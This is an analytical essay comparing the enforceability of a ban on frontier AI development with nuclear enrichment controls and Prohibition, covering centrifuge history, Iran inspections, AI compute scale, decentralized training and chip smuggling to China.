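The picture of enrichment as a gigantic industry comes from K-25, a plant the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a US government history, describes a U-shaped building almost half a mile long that covered about 44 acres. Beside it stood the largest steam power plant built until then. The project cost $500 million, five times the original estimate, and employed 12,000 workers. The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* gives a peak of just over 25,000 workers in May 1945, which may include construction crews.

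By 1945 the K-25 enrichment plant was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). The US government still kept the plant out of the newspapers until the war was over, though Soviet spies learned of the project. Plants this large became easy to find only once other countries had satellites.

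The Manhattan Project also tried gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian scientists built a reliable version. One of the captured scientists, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and a modern centrifuge plant about 50. Power Magazine puts the output of a commercial centrifuge plant in New Mexico, owned by the European company Urenco, at about 4.3 million SWU a year. Multiplying these figures gives the average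 power each method would need:

| Annual output | With centrifuges | With gaseous diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 million SWU (the New Mexico plant) | 25 megawatts | 1,230 megawatts |
| 140,000 SWU (fuel for one large reactor) | 0.8 megawatts | 40 megawatts |

The New Mexico plant can meet about a third of American demand on 25 megawatts. With diffusion, it would need the whole output of a large nuclear reactor. More worrying, Wood and colleagues point out that a plant big enough to fuel one reactor could instead make material for dozens of bombs a year. A government that wanted only one bomb a year could build a smaller plant. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp writes that such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

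In a 1960 study, since declassified, the Atomic Energy Commission contractor Union Carbide concluded that building a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" (National Security Archive, 2012). It estimated that the plant would need about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant. Union Carbide thought that a highly industrialized country could be producing bomb material in about five years, and that a non-industrial country such as Egypt could do so in eight with foreign help. That same year, the US government pressed its European allies to put their centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls.

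### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that controls on equipment could no longer do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved so much since then that nearly every country could now build one without importing anything on a control list. Small secret plants are also very hard to detect, so inspectors cannot be sure of stopping a government that builds one. Kemp concluded that policy should focus on why governments want nuclear weapons.

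The main evidence is the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries. Thirteen of them succeeded without outside help, according to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a slightly different count, of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said the technical barrier ended in the 1970s and 1980s.

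Not everyone agrees that the technical barrier has gone. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, still describes the difficulty of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium as "a major obstacle" to the spread of weapons (Carlson (2021), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region*). Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, found that at least half the weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that the successful ones generally took much longer than planned. In an interview about the book, The Diplomat's *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012), he gives export controls and inspections some of the credit but attributes most of the failures to the governments themselves, because leaders who bully their scientists and interfere in their work tend not to get a bomb.

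Iran's experience supports Hymans. It received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 and tested its first complete set of 164 linked machines in April 2006, nineteen years later. Even excluding the roughly two years when Iran suspended enrichment, this took about twice as long as Union Carbide had estimated a non-industrial country would need with help.

But Kemp and these critics disagree less than they seem to. Kemp accepts that a state has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. These controls force a country to develop its own machines and spend time fixing them. The delay can give diplomats time to act, but a competent and determined government will eventually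 get past the controls.

### How secret programs came to light

The following cases are in the public record. Some intelligence agencies knew of a program before the public did, so a program may have been discovered earlier than the date given here.

| Program | Work began | Discovery | How outsiders learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | early 1980s | 1991 | postwar inspections and a defector |
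| A. Q. Khan's supply network | 1980s | 2003–2004 | American and British intelligence, and a seized cargo |
| Iran, Natanz | 1987 or earlier | August 2002 | an exiled opposition group |
| Iran, Fordow | by 2007 | September 2009 | Western intelligence |
| North Korea, Yongbyon plant | by 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| North Korea, Kangson (suspected) | early 2000s | 2018 | intelligence sources and satellite images |

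Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and largely missed a big program elsewhere. They uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms let them search almost anywhere.

Iran hid its centrifuge work for more than 15 years before exiles revealed the Natanz site. In February 2003 it confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants there. Iran disclosed a second secret site, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, to the IAEA in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Both discoveries came late in the program but before either site had enriched uranium, which left time to respond.

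North Korea is the clearest failure to control enrichment. In July 2008, Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. Just over two years later, North Korean officials took the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker into a hall at Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear site, and said it held 2,000 centrifuges. By then the country had tested two nuclear bombs, probably made with plutonium.

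The Khan network came closest to a black market in enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. He then sold parts and drawings to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq turned down an offer because it feared a sting. In October 2003 officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which gave up its program two months later. The network operated for well over a decade, but its known customers were all governments, and only one of them, North Korea, has built a bomb.

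Almost all of these discoveries depended on spies or people who talked. Natanz, for example, was not found through its electricity use. Washington also knew about Pakistan's Kahuta plant and failed to stop it. The National Security Archive describes American efforts there as half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. Satellites made little difference at Kahuta, as in Colombia's coca fields.

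A count of known cases also can't rule out plants that nobody has found. But a country that builds a bomb usually tests it eventually, and seismometers detect the explosion.

### What inspectors know about Iran in late 2026

Under the IAEA's inspection system, known as safeguards, countries first declare their nuclear sites and material. Inspectors then check the records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. After the failure in Iraq, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives it wider access in countries that agree to it. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped complying in 2006. Inspectors cannot prevent enrichment, and their job is to warn governments early enough for them to act.

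Inspectors can no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. When Israel, joined by the United States, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months, and the agency cannot establish how much of it is left, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Since the bombing, they have inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

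Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has ever seen. It declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was also bombing target (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

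The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack again. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so it probably set the program back. But the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of what remains. Similarly, Iraq's secret enrichment effort grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. These two cases are the best evidence in the nuclear record that pressure can push a program underground, and in both the pressure was an air strike on a program that inspectors had been visiting.

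### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the legal basis for limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear-armed members will eventually disarm. Jenkins counted nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and wrote in 2014 that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. That count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal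 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Export controls make a program slower and more expensive, but they are better at stopping machines than knowledge. King's College London (2016) found that traditional controls are not enough to contain know-how, which can travel in someone's head or in a computer file, as Khan's designs did.

The United States has also offered its allies protection, which gives them less reason to want a bomb and something to lose if they build one. South Korea and Taiwan dropped weapons projects under American pressure in the 1970s, although Taiwan later resumed its work and had to be stopped again. Sanctions helped persuade Libya to give up its program and Iran to accept limits in a 2015 agreement, but they did not stop North Korea. Iran's limits lapsed in practice after the United States left the agreement. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and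 neither country ever got a nuclear weapon.

Most governments never needed that kind of pressure. Kemp notes that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but went no further, and suggests that they valued trade and good relations with the United States more than a weapon. Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation 'Danger Zone'*, argues that countries which master the technology without building a bomb are unlikely to build one later. Treaty obligations, alliances, sanctions and lack of interest nearly always operated together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But if more than a dozen countries could make centrifuges and most chose not to make bombs, their choices must have mattered a great deal.

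This makes uranium a less useful precedent for an AI ban than the ban's supporters suggest. An AI ban would get the same help only if most governments came to think that superintelligence was not worth having, as Sobel argues they should. The nuclear record is also imperfect by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, under which a single successful project could be fatal. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built their first bombs since the NPT took effect, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

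### Will hiding or detection improve faster?

Enrichment became easier to hide in the 1960s, and artificial intelligence may make it easier still by supplying expertise to less experienced teams. AI may also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog (2025) model these competing effects in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

They give hiding technology a score of 20 and detection a score of 50 in 2025, and call hiding minus detection the gap, which starts at −30. The hiding score then grows along an S-shaped curve up to a limit of 120. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis, as they did after Iraq and the Khan affair. The chance of catching a secret program is

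0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

Detection is therefore almost certain at the start. It falls to 55 percent when the two scores are equal and to about 12 percent once hiding leads by ten points. Allison and Herzog assume that countries start secret weapons programs at a rate of one every twenty years. They base this partly on the four secret efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024, two of which had begun before 1991. Adding up the attempts that would escape detection over ten years gives these chances of at least one:

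| Hiding technology doubles every | Detection improves at its past pace | Crash program to improve detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If more countries try because they expect to succeed, the chance in the seven-month case rises to 76 percent, and a crash program lowers it only to about 59 percent.

I would not put much weight on the percentages. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores by judgment, and they describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a forecast. Most of the result follows from assuming that better AI directly improves hiding. In the seven-month case, the hiding score overtakes the detection score after about a year, and nearly every later attempt succeeds. Real enrichment would still require uranium, machines and people who might talk, which is how outsiders learned of most of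 the earlier programs.

Comparing the rows is more useful. Better detection works very well when concealment technology improves slowly, and hardly at all when it improves very fast. In the fast case, Allison and Herzog recommend controlling the technology itself or reducing countries' reasons to want a bomb. Kemp had proposed the second approach in 2014, before AI was much of a consideration.

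## Is frontier AI produced more like liquor or like enriched uranium?

Training a new frontier model costs more, uses more electricity and requires scarcer equipment than enriching uranium for a bomb does today. Running or copying a finished model requires far less. "AI development" can refer to any of these activities, or to research that may produce only an idea, so whether AI is more like liquor or enriched uranium depends on which activity a ban forbids.

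### About a dozen companies

Most of the useful public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI from company filings, permits and satellite images. To add up chips of different kinds, it converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). At the end of 2025, their computing power ranged from the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. These estimates are loose, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* counts another six leading AI firms in China. That makes roughly a dozen companies in two countries, whereas Prohibition agents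 opened tens of thousands of cases a year.

The cost of a training run can be estimated by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by the hourly rent for a chip. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 350 million hours for that. At the rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the run would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) similarly puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

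But the final training run is a small part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that never came out. A newcomer would have to pay for much of this too, unless it could learn from the leaders what works. Costs have risen sharply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of serving its customers.

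Working slightly behind the frontier is much cheaper. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish most of their models, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, or about $32 million and $27 million. Neither amount is much more than Kemp's $20 million for a small centrifuge plant. These costs seem to be rising. The newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

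### A still, a centrifuge hall and a data center

A standard example in discussions of AI treaties is a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each chip uses about 700 watts at full load, or about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster draws about 130 megawatts. It could train a model the size of Grok 4 in just under five months. The table compares it with the enrichment plants described earlier and a small still that runs on one large stove burner.

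| Facility | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- |
| Still on a kitchen stove | 0.002 |
| Centrifuge plant that could fuel one large reactor | 0.8 |
| Secret centrifuge plant, in Union Carbide's 1960 study | 4 |
| Urenco's commercial centrifuge plant in New Mexico | 25 |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 |
| Largest AI data center, November 2026 | 1,037 |
| Gaseous diffusion plant with the New Mexico plant's output | 1,230 |

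The AI cluster draws as much power as 65,000 stills and about 160 times as much as a centrifuge plant that could fuel one reactor. In scale, frontier AI is more like K-25, the wartime gaseous diffusion plant, than a modern centrifuge plant. Judging by power use alone, a frontier training run should be considerably harder to hide than a centrifuge program.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 megawatts, and a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's figures leave out cooling, and about a fifth of its power estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.1 million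 Nvidia H100 chips. Building a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion.

Epoch locates these sites from company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. This is encouraging for inspectors, but the owners weren't trying to hide them. A company evading a ban would not announce its plans or apply for permits in its own name.

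The largest AI data centers are also growing quickly. Colossus 1, xAI's first large site, was the largest in the world when it reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since, and Colossus 2 now has eleven times the computing power of Colossus 1. A site the size of Colossus 1 is now midsize, but it could still train a model like Grok 4. If a ban froze the frontier at today's level, a violator would need a site as large as today's biggest to match it quickly, but a much smaller one would be enough for a slower attempt.

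### The chip supply chain

Ordinary manufacturing can now produce centrifuges, but not advanced AI chips. *Compute (AI Capabilities)* lists the same chokepoints as Miotti: Nvidia in design, ASML in lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light) and TSMC in fabrication. Nvidia and TSMC have some competitors. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own chips, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* names Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few other manufacturers.

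High-bandwidth memory is another chokepoint. These stacks of memory sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of them. Epoch AI finds that memory now accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

China is the best test of how well these chokepoints work, because it has the money, the engineers and a strong reason to get around them. It does make AI chips, but Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and Alibaba's larger data center at Zhangbei had reached about 130,000 H100e by January 2026. That is more than the 100,000 chips in the standard example, but still only about an eighth of Colossus 2. A large state can apparently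 build a domestic supply chain and remain well behind, and it is hard to imagine a criminal group building one at all.

A chokepoint gives a government control over new chips but not over those already sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five big frontier developers probably used less than half of those in operation (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)). Much of the rest runs social media feeds, image generators and other companies' chatbots. Chips are therefore more like ephedrine than uranium, because both chips and ephedrine have a large lawful market from which smugglers can divert some of the supply. Uranium also has lawful uses, but few businesses own any.

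Still, cutting off new chips would soon have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, most of the AI chips that would exist two years from now have not been made yet.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because several data centers can act together as one. If someone split the 100,000 H100s evenly among twenty sites, each site's 5,000 chips would draw about 6.5 megawatts, not much more than the secret centrifuge plant in Union Carbide's study. The sites would be much harder to see from above, but the owner would still have to obtain all 100,000 chips.

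### How much computing power is outside large data centers?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project claims that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. His team's plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, reports the team's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' sales records.

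Outsiders have found much less. By September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. That is a minimum, because the database mostly leaves out sites below about 100 megawatts and its researchers cannot demand Nvidia's customer list. Kokotajlo's number depends on governments cooperating and opening their records, and it comes from a team that wants them to do so. Even if it is right, the remainder is large. If 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were missing, that would be 300,000 H100e, three times the cluster in the standard example.

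Phones and home computers are a much smaller worry. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Small chips have too little memory and their connections are too slow, so each contributes far less than its nominal speed. A bootlegger could make liquor in one kitchen, but an AI developer could hardly collect that many household devices in secret.

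Gaming graphics cards are the most powerful consumer chips. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-center chips were only about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, though it expects the gap to reach five times by 2035. It concludes that a large stockpile of gaming cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. A state might assemble such a stockpile, but no household could afford one.

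### Training over the internet

The comparison with uranium would weaken if strangers could pool their machines to train a frontier model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the way large companies already spread one training run across several of their own data centers. The companies have fast private links and know exactly what equipment they have, whereas volunteers have ordinary internet connections.

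The connections between sites are the main technical problem. In the usual method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange and combine their corrections to the weights, and each site's set of corrections is as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion weights) this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

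Researchers have found ways to cut much of the traffic between training sites. With a method called DiLoCo, each site can work alone for up to 500 steps before it sends its combined corrections, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. Sites can also round their corrections to fewer digits or send only the largest. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the startup Prime Intellect organized, used DiLoCo and rounding. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Spreading training across sites wastes some computing. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of it, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site for the same result.

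At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier run, according to Epoch. Astral Codex Ten gave the same figure in July 2026 and noted that even the largest such run used proper AI chips in different places. Its writer may have been repeating Epoch's number, but there is no sign of a breakthrough between the two dates.

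The trend looks more threatening than the level. Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold, so the gap has been closing by a factor of four each year. If both rates held, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch doubts that they will, because the organizers would have to find an enormous number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home machines. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 top supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days that adds up to about 2 × 10^25 operations, one twenty-fifth of Grok 4. (Real training would get less out of the same machines, because they would have to communicate far more.)

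But 2 × 10^25 is also twice the cap that PauseAI proposes. A network as large as Folding@home could in principle break that cap in seven weeks without any large data center. So the stricter the cap, the less a government can rely on the size of the equipment to enforce it. A volunteer network does have another weakness, because it has to recruit thousands of strangers, any of whom might be an inspector.

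### What "AI development" covers

The precedents fit specific activities much better than they fit AI as a whole.

| Activity | What it requires | Closest precedent | What a government could control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new frontier model | Around 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars | K-25 | Chips, power and sites |
| Reinforcement learning over many sites | A finished model and hundreds of machines | A small centrifuge plant | Chips and network links |
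| Distillation | Access to a better model | Redistilling industrial alcohol | The better model's customers |
| Running or fine-tuning an open-weight model | From one laptop to a few dozen chips | Moonshine | Very little, once the model is public |
| Research on algorithms | Skilled people, and chips for large tests | None; partly centrifuge know-how | The large tests |

**Running and fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behavior. Many open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop, but the best ones are not. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek v3 takes up 671 gigabytes. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes nine of them. They would cost $360,000 to buy, at Astral Codex Ten's figure of $40,000 each, or $14 to $27 an hour to rent. A small business or a criminal gang could afford that, and the operation would not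 be visible from a satellite. A policy paper quoted in From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* calls it "extremely difficult" to detect which computers are running copies of a model.

In one respect, models are even harder to suppress than liquor. Liquor gets used up, so closing a still reduces next month's supply, whereas a copied model never runs out. Nobody can earn a bootlegger's steady income from selling copies for the same reason, but because copying is free, the supply doesn't depend on that income.

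A ban on possessing open-weight models would therefore be less effective than Prohibition against anyone determined to break it, and even the Volstead Act did not forbid people to own alcohol. If Schlangen reads the Sanders–Casar bill correctly, its ban on possession has this problem. A ban on training new open-weight models for release is far more practical, because only a few companies can afford to make good ones. *AI 2040* proposes such a ban and does not try to hunt down existing copies. Models that are already public when the ban begins would remain public, though, and in October 2026 Epoch found that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking.

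Better training methods can spread through papers, conversations and people who change jobs. Alcohol and enriched uranium can't spread this way, though centrifuge designs did when A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands. From the New World argues that banning AI papers and code would be legally and politically impossible in the United States. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* sees the free exchange of research as the weakness in any plan that controls only large clusters, because it would probably let researchers find an algorithm that needs only modest hardware.

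However, testing whether an idea works at full scale takes a lot of computing. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A government could limit these experiments by rationing chips, without restricting publication. Kokotajlo has suggested requiring AI companies to devote 80 percent of their computing power to customers and 20 percent to research and development. OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even, so its research share would fall by more than half. This would slow large experiments but have little effect on theory or small tests.

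A developer can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu think copying might help explain why MiniMax devoted a larger share of its computing to final training runs than OpenAI did, since a follower can skip many experiments. They find no such pattern at Z.ai and say three companies are too few to settle the question.

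Model distillation resembles what bootleggers did with industrial alcohol, because both need a legal industry to take from. If a ban stopped new frontier training, distillers would soon have no newer models to copy. To stop distillation itself, a government would have to make AI companies monitor their customers, and a buyer with many accounts could still collect some of the outputs it wanted.

Reinforcement learning spread over many sites is probably the hardest activity to classify as more like making liquor or more like enriching uranium. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is most of the work, and machines in different places can do it separately. They can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so slow connections do less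 harm.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing open model with 32 billion weights. When the run began, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that success would change the number of potential players in advanced AI. The run succeeded, but the model was far smaller than frontier models, and the company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. Anyone using this method also starts with a model that another company paid to train. How far an illegal developer could get with it depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve the open-weight models already in circulation.

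It would also be hard to police, because a machine generating attempts does much the same work as one answering a chatbot's users. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones that adjusted the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can pass in or out of each group of chips, so that text gets through but the corrections needed for training do not. Attempts are text, so they would get through, but every machine also has to download the updated weights regularly. At 60 megabits a second, downloading a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about 25 hours each time. A limit like that could make the method impractical for large models, at least in data centers that inspectors know about.

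## What does the smuggling of AI chips show about a black market in computing power?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway. This is the closest test so far of the prediction that an AI ban would create a black market in computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is slightly more computing power than SpaceXAI had at the time, and about 3 percent of the world's total.

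### What the United States forbids

Anyone sending advanced AI chips to China, or servers that contain them, needs a license from the US Commerce Department. The department blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100. Until January 2026 it also presumed that it would refuse applications for the H200, an improved H100. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed this to case-by-case review. The bureau requires independent testing of the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. The US government also takes a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible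 in July. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not say why.

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also covers data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, converted from the chip-performance figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All the smuggling estimates below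 cover the years before these changes.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 660,000

Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, first from chips leaving the legal supply chain and then from dealers' sales inside China.

For the first method, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most and is largely guesswork. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60.

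The estimate depends heavily on that rate. If 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e arrived, and outsiders have detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch's full simulation of this method gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an estimate for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

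Combining the two methods gives the median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the top of the range they make up most of it. The two methods agree fairly well, but they rely on some of the same cases and news reports, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation.

The alleged total may also count some chips twice. Nearly 90 percent of it comes from a prosecution involving the server maker Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000 H100e). Epoch treated these as separate because the two buyers seemed to be different companies with different suppliers. But a new indictment in December 2026 alleges that Megaspeed had a role in the Super Micro scheme, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*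 (2026). If the missing Megaspeed chips all came from Super Micro, the alleged total falls to about 170,000 H100e. Epoch's median would also fall, but by a smaller proportion, because the dealer estimate does not depend on those cases.

### Why the earlier estimate was lower

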